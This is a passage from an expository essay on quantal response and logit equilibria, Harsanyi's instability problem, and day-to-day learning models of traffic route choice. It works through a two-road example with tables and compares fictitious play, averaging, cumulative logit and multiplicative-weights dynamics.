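The first two terms are the total that Beckmann and colleagues minimized to find the Wardrop equilibrium. The new term is minus the entropy of the split, divided by r. Setting the slope to zero gives

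3x − 1 = ln((1 − x)/x)/r,

where the left side is how many hours longer road 1 takes than road 2. The quantity is strictly convex, so there is exactly one solution for each r.

### The gap that an unequal split needs

Rosenthal (1989), in *A bounded-rationality approach to the study of noncooperative games*, let players choose options that are not best responses. The probability of choosing an option only had to be a nondecreasing function of its expected payoff, so two options with the same expected payoff must have the same probability. This is natural, because a player who sees no difference between two options has no reason to favor either. According to Li and colleagues, Rosenthal proposed this approach to try to solve Harsanyi's instability problem.

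Logit response obeys Rosenthal's principle. Dividing the formula for one option by the formula for another gives

p₂/p₁ = exp(r·(u₂ − u₁)),

and therefore

u₂ − u₁ = ln(p₂/p₁)/r.

Under logit response, options with equal payoffs have equal probabilities, whatever the value of r. For option 2 to be twice as likely as option 1, its payoff must be higher by ln 2/r, or about 0.693/r. Because the options used in a mixed equilibrium of an ordinary game have exactly tied payoffs, that equilibrium can be a logit equilibrium only if it uses every available option with equal probability. Matching pennies meets this condition at every r, but the two-roads game never does, because its equilibrium has a one-to-two split.

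Other response rules also split a tie equally. Rosenthal also considered probabilities that rise in a straight line with payoffs. Evenly spread private tastes produce this kind of rule, so the drivers in the earlier example, whose liking for road 1 was worth up to three minutes either way, were following one. An older rule, which the psychologist Duncan Luce derived from axioms in 1959, makes each probability proportional to a power of the payoff. It depends on the ratio between payoffs instead of the difference, so it may suit cases where people make bigger errors when more is at stake.

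Logit gives tied options equal probability, so the split depends on how the modeler lists the options. Suppose two roads both take 40 minutes regardless of traffic, and drivers on road 2 can pass a small traffic island on either side. With two options, logit sends half the drivers along each road. If the modeler lists the two sides of the island as separate routes, each of the three routes has probability 1/3, and road 2 gets two thirds of the drivers. This happens because logit treats the errors for the three routes as independent, although a driver who underestimates the time on road 2 will do so for both sides of the island. As Li and colleagues report, Daganzo and Sheffi avoided this problem by giving each stretch of road its own normally distributed error. Routes that share most of their length then share most of their error, and road 2 keeps about half the drivers.

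### The two roads at different sensitivities

The equation for the two roads has no closed solution, but it is easy to solve numerically.

| Sensitivity r, per hour | Share on road 1 | Extra time on road 1 | r times the gap in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 30 minutes | 0 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 17 minutes | 0.287 |
| 10 | 0.353 | 3.6 minutes | 0.604 |
| 100 | 0.336 | 25 seconds | 0.683 |
| 1,000 | 0.334 | 2.5 seconds | 0.692 |
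| Limit | 0.333 | 0 | 0.693 |

As r grows, the share approaches the Wardrop share of 1/3, and for large r it exceeds 1/3 by about 0.23/r. The gap in travel time shrinks to zero, but drivers become more sensitive to it at the same rate. The split depends on r times the gap, which approaches ln 2. A driver at r = 1,000 therefore responds to a gap of 2.5 seconds almost exactly as a driver at r = 100 responds to a gap of 25 seconds.

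So the order of the limits matters. If we first make the travel times equal and then raise r, each road has probability 1/2 at every r. If we let traffic settle at each r and then raise it, the share goes to 1/3. Under logit, the unequal split arises only as a limit of states in which the roads don't tie.

Li and colleagues object to this use of the limit. As the errors vanish, the payoffs become almost identical, but the choice probabilities stay different. They think a sensible person should become closer to indifferent as the payoffs converge, as Rosenthal's principle suggests. As with very small private tastes, drivers may not notice the difference in payoffs. At r = 10,000, the whole one-to-two split depends on a quarter of a second. Li and colleagues also point out that a theory of bounded rationality can't explain the Wardrop equilibrium by converging to it, because the drivers' rationality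 is no longer bounded in the limit.

At moderate values of r the theory is more believable. Suppose a driver expects a share x on road 1. Best response jumps from always taking road 1 to never taking it as x passes 1/3, with any probability allowed at the tie. Under logit response, the probability of taking road 1 is

1/(1 + exp(r·(3x − 1))),

which falls smoothly as x rises. At r = 10 it is 73% when x is 0.30, 50% when x is 1/3, and 38% when x is 0.35. There is only one response to every x, so nobody needs a further rule to break ties. The curve gets steeper near 1/3 as r grows, but it always passes through one half there. An equilibrium has to be a point where the response equals x, and this happens a little to the right of 1/3.

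The drawback of the smooth curve is that traffic no longer settles at the original equilibrium. At r = 1 the average trip takes 41.6 minutes instead of 40, a small loss, but drivers on road 1 travel for 17 minutes longer than the others. If the errors are mistakes, each of those drivers would gain by switching.

The equilibrium also depends on the sensitivity r, which nobody can observe directly. Any share of drivers on road 1 between 1/3 and 1/2 is the equilibrium for some r. Li and colleagues consider this flexibility useful for matching observed traffic but awkward for forecasting, because r may vary between places, periods and groups of people. For example, a planner who sees 40% of drivers on road 1 could estimate r as ln(1.5)/0.2, or about 2, but would need another road layout to test the estimate.

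### Noise in the coordination game

The same gap formula moves the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game in the opposite direction from the road example, where the less popular option has to become slower and so needs more drivers. In the coordination game, each player chooses A with probability 1/3 and B with probability 2/3, so under logit response B must have a slightly higher payoff than A. A's payoff falls only if the other player chooses A less often, so the equilibrium probability of A drops below 1/3. At r = 10 it is 0.306, and the payoffs are 0.61 for A and 0.69 for B.

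Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, call the movement toward one half a "pull to center". In one of their examples, a battle of the sexes, players get 6 for meeting at their own favorite place, 2 for meeting at the other's, and nothing for missing each other. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player goes to the other's favorite place with probability 0.25. With a logit sensitivity of 0.4, that probability rises to about 0.39.

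Noise can also remove the mixed equilibrium. In the coordination game, when r is below about 3.1, the only logit equilibrium has both players choosing A more than half the time. At r = 1, they choose it with probability 0.80. As r increases from zero, the probability of A in this equilibrium rises continuously from one half toward 1. When r reaches about 3.1, two more equilibria appear together, at a point where both players choose A with probability about 0.12. As r grows further, one approaches both-B and the other approaches the mixed equilibrium.

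McKelvey and Palfrey proved that logit equilibria can approach only Nash equilibria as the errors vanish. They also used the path that starts at r = 0 to select a single Nash equilibrium, which works in nearly all games. In the coordination game, this path leads to both-A. The mixed equilibrium is also a limit of logit equilibria, but only of those on the separate curve that begins at r = 3.1.

### Can the errors fit anything?

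Unlike logit, a freely chosen error distribution can produce an uneven split between two roads that take equally long. Suppose a third of the drivers have a liking for road 1 worth two minutes and the rest have a dislike of it worth one minute, so the average taste is zero. When the travel times are equal, the first group takes road 1 and the second takes road 2, and this one-to-two split keeps the times equal. Every driver strictly prefers the road they take.

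The trouble is that the modeler assumed the one third instead of deriving it. If engineers widen road 1 so that its travel time falls from 2x to x hours, the new equilibrium has 49.2% of the drivers on road 1, which is now faster by exactly one minute. All the drivers who dislike road 1 are then indifferent, and we again have to explain why the right number of them take it.

Haile and colleagues proved that in any game with finitely many players and options, any pattern of behavior that gives every option positive probability is a quantal response equilibrium for some error distributions. This remains true if the errors must be independent and have mean zero, or if they must all have the same distribution but may depend on one another.

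Goeree and colleagues (2005) illustrated both cases. Suppose option 1 pays 1 and option 2 pays 2. In the first case, option 2 has no error, and the error on option 1 is +2 with probability 0.99 and −198 with probability 0.01. This error has a mean of zero, but the player chooses the worse option 99% of the time. In the second case, the error on option 2 is uniformly distributed between 0 and 20. The error on option 1 is 2 higher, with 20 subtracted from any value above 20. Both errors have the same distribution, but the player chooses the worse option 90% of the time.

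Researchers had often supported quantal response equilibrium by showing how well it fitted behavior in some game. Haile and colleagues conclude that a good fit in a single game is uninformative, however many times people play it, unless the researcher has restricted the errors in advance. They present this as a problem for testing the theory, not as evidence against it.

Goeree and colleagues had seen an earlier draft and replied by restricting the response rule itself. In what they call a regular quantal response equilibrium, the rule has to satisfy four conditions:

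- every option has a positive probability,
- the probabilities change smoothly with the payoffs,
- raising an option's payoff, with the others fixed, raises its probability, and
- an option with a higher payoff has a higher probability.

The second and fourth conditions together imply that tied options are equally likely. Suppose two options had the same payoff but option 1 was more likely. By the fourth condition, even a tiny increase in the payoff of option 2 would make option 2 more likely than option 1. The probabilities would therefore jump, which would violate the second condition.

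These conditions restrict the possible equilibria. In the two-road example, fewer than half the drivers can take road 1 only if it is slower, which requires more than a third of them to take it. More than half can take it only if it is faster, which is impossible because road 1 is slower with that many drivers. So in every regular equilibrium, the share of drivers on road 1 is between 1/3 and 1/2, a sixth of the full range. In ordinary matching pennies, the only regular equilibrium has each player choosing heads or tails with equal probability.

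Goeree and colleagues also consider a version of matching pennies in which player 1 wins 9 instead of 1 when both coins show heads, while player 2's payoffs stay the same. In the Nash equilibrium, player 1 still shows heads half the time, and player 2's probability of heads drops to 1/6. In a regular quantal response equilibrium, player 1 shows heads more than half the time, and more often as the prize grows. This is easier to believe than the Nash prediction that a player's own prize doesn't affect their behavior, and it agrees with laboratory results.

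The fourth condition holds if the errors are interchangeable, meaning that swapping the errors of any two options leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Otherwise it can fail, even with independent normal errors. Suppose three options pay 1, 2 and 3, and the error variance is 10 for the first option and 0.01 for the other two. The player then picks the worst option about a quarter of the time and hardly ever picks the middle one, because only the worst option's error is often large enough to lift it above the best option.

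In their 2018 paper, Goeree and colleagues call the criticism irrelevant because practically all applications assume independent and identically distributed errors. That is a fair defense of those applications, but it means that much of the theory's content comes from the assumption, which can be plainly wrong, as the traffic island shows. The assumption also doesn't always restrict the predictions much. Haile and colleagues discuss a game with three options, one of which is almost never worth choosing. Logit equilibria can match nearly any division between the other two, as long as a particular one gets at least half.

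Haile and colleagues prefer to compare behavior across games, assuming that the errors stay the same when the payoffs change. They rank a player's options by how much each one's expected payoff has improved relative to the average. If the assumption holds, the combined probability of the most improved options must not fall, however many of them are counted. This test would rule out the hand-made tastes for road 1 if drivers failed to respond when the engineers widened it. The assumption may be too strong, since people may make larger errors when the stakes are higher.

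When applied to Harsanyi's problem, quantal response with unrestricted errors can support any probabilities for tied options but doesn't explain any of them. The usual restrictions on errors make the theory testable, but they also force tied options to be equally likely.

### Correlated errors and small samples

Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, weaken the restriction on how errors depend on one another. They imagine a retailer that forecasts the profit at several prices but finds out the actual profit only at the price it charges. With experience it can learn how far off its forecasts tend to be at each price, but not how the errors at different prices are related, because it never sees two of them for the same day. They assume the retailer optimistically supposes that the errors are related in whatever way makes the best available price look most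 profitable on average.

Under their response rule, if two options are still tied after the errors are included, the player may choose either, and the theory allows any choice probabilities that some tie-breaking rule would produce. Without errors, this rule is ordinary best response, and Harsanyi's problem returns in full. When the errors vary smoothly, such ties have probability zero.

Smooth errors can still split a tie in payoffs unequally. Suppose three roads are equally fast, and a driver's errors are spread evenly over two minutes either way for the first two roads and four minutes either way for the third. The optimistic rule then gives probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. The third road gets more because a road with larger errors is more likely to look exceptionally good. If all three roads had the same error distribution, each would get a third. The unequal split reflects how uncertain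 drivers are about each road, so it would match the equilibrium proportions only by coincidence.

Gui and Taşkesen find that their theory, like unrestricted quantal response, cannot be refuted if players may hold any beliefs about the errors. Fixing the distribution of each option's error, and leaving only the dependence between the errors open, makes the theory testable. Logit response is one special case, and another gives some options a probability of exactly zero, which ordinary logit never does.

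*Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) changes the information people have when they apply the logit formula. Each person observes the choices of k randomly drawn others and treats the shares in that sample as the shares in the population. In the two-road example, a driver would ask k others which road they took and calculate the travel times from their answers.

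With a sensitivity of 10, drivers who know the true shares put 35.3% of the traffic on road 1, which makes it 3.6 minutes slower than the other road. If they each ask a hundred others instead, the share on road 1 is about 36%. If they each ask ten, it is 38.6%, and road 1 is 9.5 minutes slower. Drivers who ask only one other person almost always take the road that person didn't, so the traffic splits in half.

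Because the logit curve bends, sampling errors don't cancel out, even though a driver is about as likely to overestimate the traffic on road 1 as to underestimate it. When the probability of taking road 1 is below one half, an underestimate raises that probability by more than an equally large overestimate lowers it.

Osawa expresses this as a change in the payoffs. Even with full information, a logit equilibrium is the ordinary equilibrium of a game in which each option's payoff includes a bonus of −ln(its share)/r. On the two roads at r = 10, the bonus is 6.2 minutes for road 1 and 2.6 minutes for road 2, and the difference is the same 3.6-minute gap as before. For large samples, sampling adds a second bonus, which Osawa calls a variance premium, for options whose estimated payoffs vary more relative to the rest. When payoffs are not linear in the shares, a third adjustment accounts for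 the curvature.

Greater sensitivity doesn't make up for a small sample. If each driver asks ten others and takes whichever road looks faster from their answers, 39.5% of the traffic ends up on road 1, compared with a third at the Wardrop equilibrium. No sample of ten can contain exactly a third, so every driver strictly prefers one road. Osawa shows that in games like this one, where payoffs are proportional to the shares, equilibria near a mixed equilibrium that uses every option approach it if the sample size k grows while the logit noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The distance falls at the same rate, so drivers have to ask four times as many people to halve it.

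In the coordination game, small samples can eliminate the mixed equilibrium. Suppose each person observes two others. If one of the two chooses A, the observer estimates A's share at one half, which is enough to make A the better choice. If a share p of the population chooses A, the chance of seeing at least one A is 1 − (1 − p)², which is larger than p whenever p is between 0 and 1, so A spreads. Osawa proves that such a game has only one sampling logit equilibrium at any level of noise. As the noise vanishes, this equilibrium approaches the one in which both players choose A.

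## Learning from accumulated experience

Drivers who choose a road every day can use their experience from earlier days. That experience may differ between two roads that take equally long today, so it could lead drivers to split unequally between them. Whether it does depends on how they turn past travel times into choices.

### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed the oldest learning rule of this kind, fictitious play, in 1951. Each player assumes that the others will choose each option as often as they have in the past, and plays a best response to those frequencies.

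On the two roads, this means everyone takes the road with the lower average time so far. Suppose road 1's total starts half an hour higher. Everyone then takes road 2, where the trip lasts an hour, while the empty road 1 takes no time. Road 1 now has the lower average, so everyone takes it the next day and spends two hours there. Road 2 then has the lower average for two days, and the three-day pattern repeats. In the long run, both roads average 40 minutes and road 1 gets a third of all trips, as in equilibrium. But the traffic is never in equilibrium on any day, and the average trip takes 80 minutes because all the drivers are always on the same road.

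Fictitious play can reach a mixed equilibrium only in its long-run frequencies, and in some games even these do not converge. Li and colleagues recount the early results. Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies converge in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Miyasawa extended this in 1961 to all two-player games with two options each. In 1964, Shapley found a game with three options each in which the frequencies never converge.

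In Shapley's game, player 1 wins a point by choosing the same option as player 2. Player 2 wins a point by choosing the option that comes next after player 1's, in the order 1, 2, 3 and back to 1. The only equilibrium gives every option probability 1/3. Under fictitious play, the players cycle through the three options. Each spell without a switch lasts about 47% longer than the one before, because it has to outweigh a growing record of past play. The frequencies therefore keep swinging however long the game lasts.

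Small differences in people's payoffs can help learning reach a mixed equilibrium, because people don't all switch options at the same moment. Fudenberg and Kreps showed in 1993 that a learning process can reach the equilibrium of Harsanyi's disturbed game. In *Learning Purified Mixed Equilibria*, Ellison and Fudenberg (1998) studied large populations with small private payoff differences, concentrating on games with three options per player. They found that equilibria in which players use every option are typically stable in zero-sum games but, under a condition on how the payoff differences are balanced, typically unstable in symmetric games. Stability often depends on the distribution of those differences, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves almost unrestricted.

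### Logit choice on average past costs

Traffic researchers usually combine learning with logit choice. A driver's valuation of a road, s, is a running average of its past costs:

s(t) = (1 − w)·s(t−1) + w·c(t−1),

where c(t−1) is yesterday's cost and w is the weight on it. The driver then applies the logit formula to the valuations, with high values counting against a road.

If traffic settles, the costs stop changing and each average converges to the current cost. Drivers then apply logit to current costs, so traffic is in stochastic user equilibrium. Averaging therefore can't produce an unequal split between roads with equal costs, because drivers value those roads equally.

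Traffic may not settle at all. Horowitz (1984), in *The stability of stochastic equilibrium in a two-link transportation network*, analyzed three models of how drivers learn to choose between two roads. Even where convergence was certain, it could be too slow to justify assuming that traffic is usually near equilibrium. Traffic could also settle at volumes other than the equilibrium ones, typically depending on the initial volumes or drivers' initial perceptions. According to Li and colleagues, Horowitz's stability results fail when the random errors are zero, because choices then jump from one road to the other at a tie.

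The same difficulty appears gradually as r rises. On the two roads, if a share x of the drivers takes road 1, raising its relative valuation by one minute drives enough of them away to make it 3r·x(1 − x) minutes faster. Small disturbances die out only if

w < 2/(1 + 3r·x(1 − x)).

| Sensitivity r, per hour | Share on road 1 at rest | Largest stable weight on yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.429 | any |
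| 10 | 0.353 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.336 | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.334 | 0.3% |

At r = 1,000, traffic is stable only if drivers hardly react to the previous day's traffic. *The Dynamics and equilibria of day-to-day traffic assignment models* (Watling and Hazelton, 2003) gives an example in which the range of stable weights shrinks to nothing as r grows without limit. A modeler therefore can't reach the Wardrop equilibrium by fixing w and raising r.

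Compte (2025), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, uses this instability to predict a limit on learning. McKelvey and Palfrey had suggested that players estimate payoffs more precisely as they gain experience, which would raise r over time. Compte objects that experience improves estimates only while other people's behavior is stable. In this account, r starts at 0 and rises slowly, and at each value players respond repeatedly to the latest choice probabilities. The barrier to learning is the value of r at which these responses stop converging. On the two roads, where the latest probabilities correspond to w = 1, I get r ≈ 1.37 per hour, with 41.6% of the drivers on road 1 and a gap of 15 minutes.

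Compte proves that such a barrier exists whenever a game has only mixed equilibria, apart from special cases. A small change in one player's probabilities changes the other's log odds by r times the resulting change in payoffs. Near an isolated mixed equilibrium, a large enough r makes each response bigger than the change that caused it, so the barrier normally stops players short of the equilibrium. In matching pennies, responses stop converging at r = 1 per dollar, but players are already at the equilibrium because it is the logit equilibrium at every r. In some other games, the barrier keeps players from a strict equilibrium. In one version of a four-option game, players choose the equilibrium option with a probability of only 34%. Compte acknowledges that more gradual adjustment would raise the barrier, as a smaller w does on the two roads.

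### Adding costs up instead of averaging them

Li and colleagues changed one thing in the averaging model. In their cumulative logit model, drivers add new costs to the old valuation without scaling the old one down:

s(t) = s(t−1) + h(t)·c(t−1),

where h(t) is the weight on new costs. If h is always 1, the valuation is simply the total time the road has taken on all past days, plus any initial valuation. Drivers again apply the logit formula to s with a fixed sensitivity r.

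The table follows the two roads with r = 1 per hour, h = 1 and no initial preference.

| Day | Share on road 1 | Extra time on road 1 that day | Valuation gap before the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 30 minutes | 0 |
| 1 | 37.8% | 8.0 minutes | 30.0 minutes |
| 2 | 34.7% | 2.4 minutes | 38.0 minutes |
| 3 | 33.8% | 48 seconds | 40.4 minutes |
| 4 | 33.5% | 16 seconds | 41.2 minutes |
| Limit | 33.3% | 0 | 41.6 minutes |

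The valuation gap is the sum of all the daily differences so far. It stops growing when the roads tie, but it doesn't go away. In the limit, for any two routes still in use,

s₁ − s₂ = ln(p₂/p₁)/r,

which is ln 2 hours, or 41.6 minutes, in this case. So the logit formula can give road 2 twice the probability of road 1 although both now take 40 minutes.

It also follows that traffic can settle only at a Wardrop equilibrium. If one route took longer than another every day, its valuation would keep getting worse and drivers would keep leaving it, so it would eventually lose all its traffic. When drivers average their travel times instead, a slower route always keeps some traffic.

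The tabenchmark software test *dtd-cumlog* ran both rules with the same code on a network with two routes and four units of traffic. The equilibrium puts 2.5 units on the first route. At r = 1, adding up costs led to 2.5 units on that route, and averaging them led to 2.374, the stochastic user equilibrium.

### When the process converges

Li and colleagues prove that the model reaches a Wardrop equilibrium from any finite starting valuations if either of two conditions holds:

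- h(t) shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all days is infinite, or
- h stays constant and below 1/(2rL), where L measures how strongly route costs respond to changes in route choice.

The costs must also be smooth and satisfy a condition on their slopes. This condition holds if each road's cost depends only on its own traffic and never falls as traffic grows. It can also hold when traffic on one road affects the cost of another, as long as these effects are not too asymmetric.

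The infinite sum of the weights prevents drivers from settling too early. With r = 1 and weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the total weight is only about 1.64. The traffic split then settles with 36.1% of drivers on road 1, which stays five minutes slower.

The proof tracks how far the current probabilities p are from the equilibrium probabilities p*, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ p*ₖ ln(p*ₖ/pₖ),

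which is zero only when the two are equal. When the steps are small, one day of learning changes D by about

−rh·Σ(pₖ − p*ₖ)cₖ + ½(rh)²·V,

where V is the variance of travel cost among drivers that day. The sum in the first term is the extra cost drivers pay, at today's travel times, compared with dividing themselves in the equilibrium proportions. Congestion makes it positive away from equilibrium, because the overused routes are the slow ones. The first term therefore pulls traffic toward equilibrium, and the second represents overshooting.

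On the two roads, the pull is −3rh(x − 1/3)² and the overshoot is 4.5(rh)²·x(1 − x)(x − 1/3)². Near x = 1/3, the pull is stronger than the overshoot if rh is below 3. As h shrinks to zero, the overshoot becomes negligible compared with the pull at any r, because the overshoot is proportional to h² and the pull is proportional to h.

For general networks, Li and colleagues show that D can't increase if h is below their bound. The probabilities then get ever closer to one particular equilibrium along some sequence of days, and since their distance from it never rises, they stay close to it on all later days too. The bound is cautious. On the two roads L is 2, so the theorem covers only values of rh below 1/4, although small disturbances die out for values up to 3.

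Beyond that point, learning breaks down. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, studied the same update with a constant weight on two roads whose costs are proportional to traffic. Let b be the equilibrium share of one road, and let a be rh times total traffic times the sum of the two cost slopes. Traffic moves away from the equilibrium if

a > 2/(b(1 − b)).

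For the two roads here, a = 3rh and the threshold is a = 9, which again gives rh = 3. When the equilibrium split is unequal and a is large enough, the process is chaotic, meaning that some nearly identical starting points lead to paths that repeatedly separate. Since a grows with traffic, a city can cross the threshold even if its drivers learn the same way as before. At rh = 2, it would cross if traffic rose by more than 50%.

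If r = 10, h = 1 and the drivers start evenly divided, the share on road 1 approaches a three-day cycle of about 0.7%, 99.3% and almost zero. The share averages exactly 1/3 over the cycle, as Chotibut and colleagues prove it must, but the average trip takes 79 minutes instead of 40. Fictitious play produces almost the same cycle.

### A third route that nobody should use

Li and colleagues illustrate their model with three routes and three units of traffic. The routes cost x₁, x₂ + 1 and x₃ + 2.25, where xᵢ is the traffic on route i. In equilibrium, route 1 carries two units and route 2 carries one, so both cost 2, while the empty route 3 would cost 2.25. The example uses r = 0.25, h = 1 and starting valuations of zero. Calculating the updates directly gives the following results.

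| Day | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Valuation gap, 2 over 1 | Valuation gap, 3 over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 42.6% | 33.2% | 24.3% | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 57.5% | 30.7% | 11.8% | 2.51 | 6.33 |
| 8 | 63.3% | 30.4% | 6.3% | 2.93 | 9.22 |
| 12 | 64.9% | 31.2% | 4.0% | 2.93 | 11.17 |
| Limit | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 2.77 | infinite |

After day 12, when Li and colleagues write that the process has reached equilibrium, routes 1 and 2 have nearly equal costs, but 4% of the drivers are still on route 3, whose cost is over 20% higher. Route 3's share doesn't fall below 1% until day 29, and takes about nine weeks to fall below 0.1%. The last drivers leave slowly because route 3 ends up only 0.25 worse than the others, which multiplies its odds by exp(−0.25 · 0.25) each day, a drop of about 6%.

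The theorem also does not cover this example, although the process still converges. With L = 3, a constant h would have to be below 2/3 for the theorem to apply.

### Different sensitivities, drivers and starting points

Li and colleagues ran most of their tests on a small network with four routes. With h(t) = 1/(t + 1), the model converged at r = 10, 20 and 40, and a higher r made it slower at first and faster near the end. With h fixed at 1, it converged at r = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, but not at r = 2.5. At r = 1, it came within their very strict tolerance in fewer than 30 days. When h instead grew in proportion to the fourth root of t + 1, the model diverged at r = 1.

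Another test divided the drivers into four equal classes, with sensitivities of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. The traffic on every road was the same as with identical drivers, but the least sensitive drivers spread almost evenly over the four routes, while the most sensitive ones stopped using two of them.

In the two-road example, suppose half the drivers have r = 0.1 and half have r = 10. In the limit, all of them have the same valuation gap of about 9.5 minutes, but 49.6% of the first group and 17.1% of the second take road 1, which averages out to a third. So drivers who face the same tie can have different choice probabilities, and none of them needs to have the equilibrium ones.

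The final tests used 2,000 random sets of starting valuations on a small network laid out like the earlier one with a bridge halfway. All starting points led to the same equilibrium traffic on each road but to different route choices. Starting valuations of zero gave route shares of 18%, 28%, 42% and 12%, the most evenly spread of all the possible equilibria. Li and colleagues leave open whether starting from zero gives the most even spread in general.

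In the bridge network, a route's total cost is the sum of its two roads' total costs, and the logit formula turns sums into products, so drivers who start with no preferences choose the second road independently of the first. If their starting valuations link the two choices, that link persists. Suppose 40% of drivers take the northern and then the eastern road, 40% take the southern and then the western, and 10% take each of the other two routes. Every road carries half the traffic, so all routes have equal costs and the gaps between their valuations don't change.

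This dependence on starting valuations doesn't affect anyone's travel time, but it makes route choice hard to predict, because a planner can't observe those valuations. Smith, Hazelton and Lo (2013), in *The Long Term Behaviour of Day-to-Day Traffic Assignment Models*, describe it as a feature of some learning models without randomness. Under certain assumptions, models with random day-to-day variation settle into the same long-run distribution wherever they start.

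On a standard test network based on the city of Sioux Falls, an equilibrium can use from 557 to 770 routes. Li and colleagues offered drivers 1,238 routes, including all 770. From every starting point they tested, the model kept exactly those 770 in use, but they have not proved that this always happens.

### Has the model solved Harsanyi's problem?

In the published version of their paper, Li and colleagues say that their theory "solves the instability problem posed by Harsanyi". They have a good case as regards the proportions, because their model derives the one-to-two split from the drivers' experience, and drivers need neither inertia nor knowledge of how many others use each road.

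The process can make up for arbitrary tie-breaking by some drivers. Suppose a tenth of them ignore the past and toss fair coins every day. Road 1 is then slightly slower for a while, so the other drivers' valuations of it worsen until only 31.5% of them use it. Road 1 then carries a third of the traffic again, and the roads are equally fast. This works as long as fewer than two thirds of the drivers toss coins. If 70% do, road 1 still carries 35% of the traffic after everyone else has left it, and it stays three minutes slower.

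But an individual driver still has no reason to follow the valuations. At the limit both roads take 40 minutes every day, so a driver who always takes road 1 loses nothing. The valuation gap reflects time that drivers have already spent. In the example with r = 1, the first day alone accounts for 30 of the gap's 41.6 minutes, so years later drivers still avoid road 1 mostly because it was slow that day. The valuations therefore explain a habit, which is useful for predicting traffic, but they don't answer Harsanyi's question about what incentive a player has to keep to the equilibrium proportions.

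If drivers treated the past as evidence about the future, the natural measure would be the average difference, which shrinks toward zero. After 1,000 days, the total gap of 41.6 minutes averages 2.5 seconds a day. A total over t days is t times the average, so logit choice on totals with sensitivity r is the same as logit choice on averages with sensitivity r·t. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, in which players maximize their average payoff plus a bonus for spreading their choices, with a weight on the bonus that falls in proportion to 1/(t + 1).

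After 1,000 days, drivers respond to an average difference of 2.5 seconds with a sensitivity of 1,000 per hour, the same numbers as in the stochastic user equilibrium at r = 1,000. Li and colleagues objected to Harsanyi's limit because payoffs became almost identical while choice probabilities stayed different. The same objection applies to their own model when we write it in terms of averages. They acknowledge the equivalence, but say that the averaging version, with its exactly matched changes in weight and sensitivity, has no reasonable behavioral explanation. They find adding up costs more natural. It may be, but the two versions predict identical choices, so we can't use traffic data to determine which is right.

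Li and colleagues also tested a slightly inexact match, for example when the weight on new costs is 1/(t + 1)^0.99 instead of 1/(t + 1). The exact version reached their target precision in less than a month, while four altered versions were still far from it after 100,000 days. They couldn't explain the slowdown. A likely reason is that in the altered versions the valuation gap, multiplied by the sensitivity, shrinks or grows a little each day, and only a real difference in travel time can offset this. On the two roads, the example above would need a difference of about three thousandths of a second after 100,000 days, which is enough to miss a very strict numerical target but would make no difference to drivers.

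Ordinary forgetting matters more. Suppose drivers lose a fraction d of their old valuation every day:

s(t) = (1 − d)·s(t−1) + h·c(t−1).

If traffic settles, s equals (h/d)·c, so drivers apply logit to current costs with sensitivity rh/d, which is again a stochastic user equilibrium. If r = 1, h = 1 and drivers forget 1% a day, the effective sensitivity is 100 and road 1 stays 25 seconds slower. The unequal split can persist with exactly equal costs only if drivers never forget.

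New drivers have a similar effect. If 1% of the drivers retire each day and their replacements start with no preference, road 1 has to stay nearly half a minute slower for the newcomers to learn to avoid it. Both gaps are small enough that a planner could reasonably ignore them, but they reintroduce the small payoff difference that the model was meant not to need.

The model also assumes that drivers learn the travel times on all routes, including those they didn't take. If they added up only the times they experienced themselves, the road they used more often would have a larger total and look worse for that reason. In the two-road example, such drivers would settle with 41% on road 1, where the trip would take 50 minutes, compared with 35 on road 2. Computer scientists correct for this by dividing each observed loss, here a travel time, by the probability of having chosen that option, but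 this is a demanding calculation to expect of commuters.

### Where adding up payoffs leads away from equilibrium

Computer scientists know the cumulative logit rule as exponential weights, or multiplicative weights. It belongs to a family of rules called "follow the regularized leader", in which players choose the mix of options that would have maximized their total past payoff, minus a penalty for concentrating on too few options. These rules can guarantee that a player does nearly as well on average as the best single option would have done. That guarantee doesn't ensure that play reaches equilibrium, and Li and colleagues' theorem relies on congestion for that.

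In the coordination game, the pull in the formula for D has the wrong sign, because an option gets better as more people choose it.

Matching pennies has no pull because the two players' contributions to the sum in the first term cancel. When player 1 shows heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q, the contributions are −4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2) for player 1 and +4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2) for player 2, so only the overshoot remains. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) uses the KL divergence to show that play moves away from the equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players use all their options. The slope condition in Li and colleagues' theorem excludes such games because the players' effects on each other are equal and opposite.

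If rh is 0.1 in matching pennies, a small distance from equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per round and doubles in about 140 rounds. With r = 1 and shrinking weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a small deviation still nearly doubles and then never shrinks. In the continuous-time limit, the overshoot disappears and the probabilities circle the equilibrium at a constant KL divergence from it, as *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) illustrates for matching pennies. Imitation produces the same motion.

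With constant weights, the spiral continues outward until players nearly always choose a single option, though which one keeps changing. *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* proves this for any constant weight, however small. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* points out that the players' average probabilities still come close to equilibrium when the weight is small. Someone who looked only at the totals for a long series of games might conclude that the players had learned to mix evenly, even if each had shown the same side for long stretches.

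A small change to the learning rule can reverse the result. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) show in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that play itself converges in zero-sum problems under an "optimistic" version of multiplicative weights, which counts the latest payoffs twice and subtracts the previous ones, so players anticipate the direction in which their opponent is moving. Whether learning leads to a mixed equilibrium can therefore depend on a detail of the learning rule that the game does not determine.

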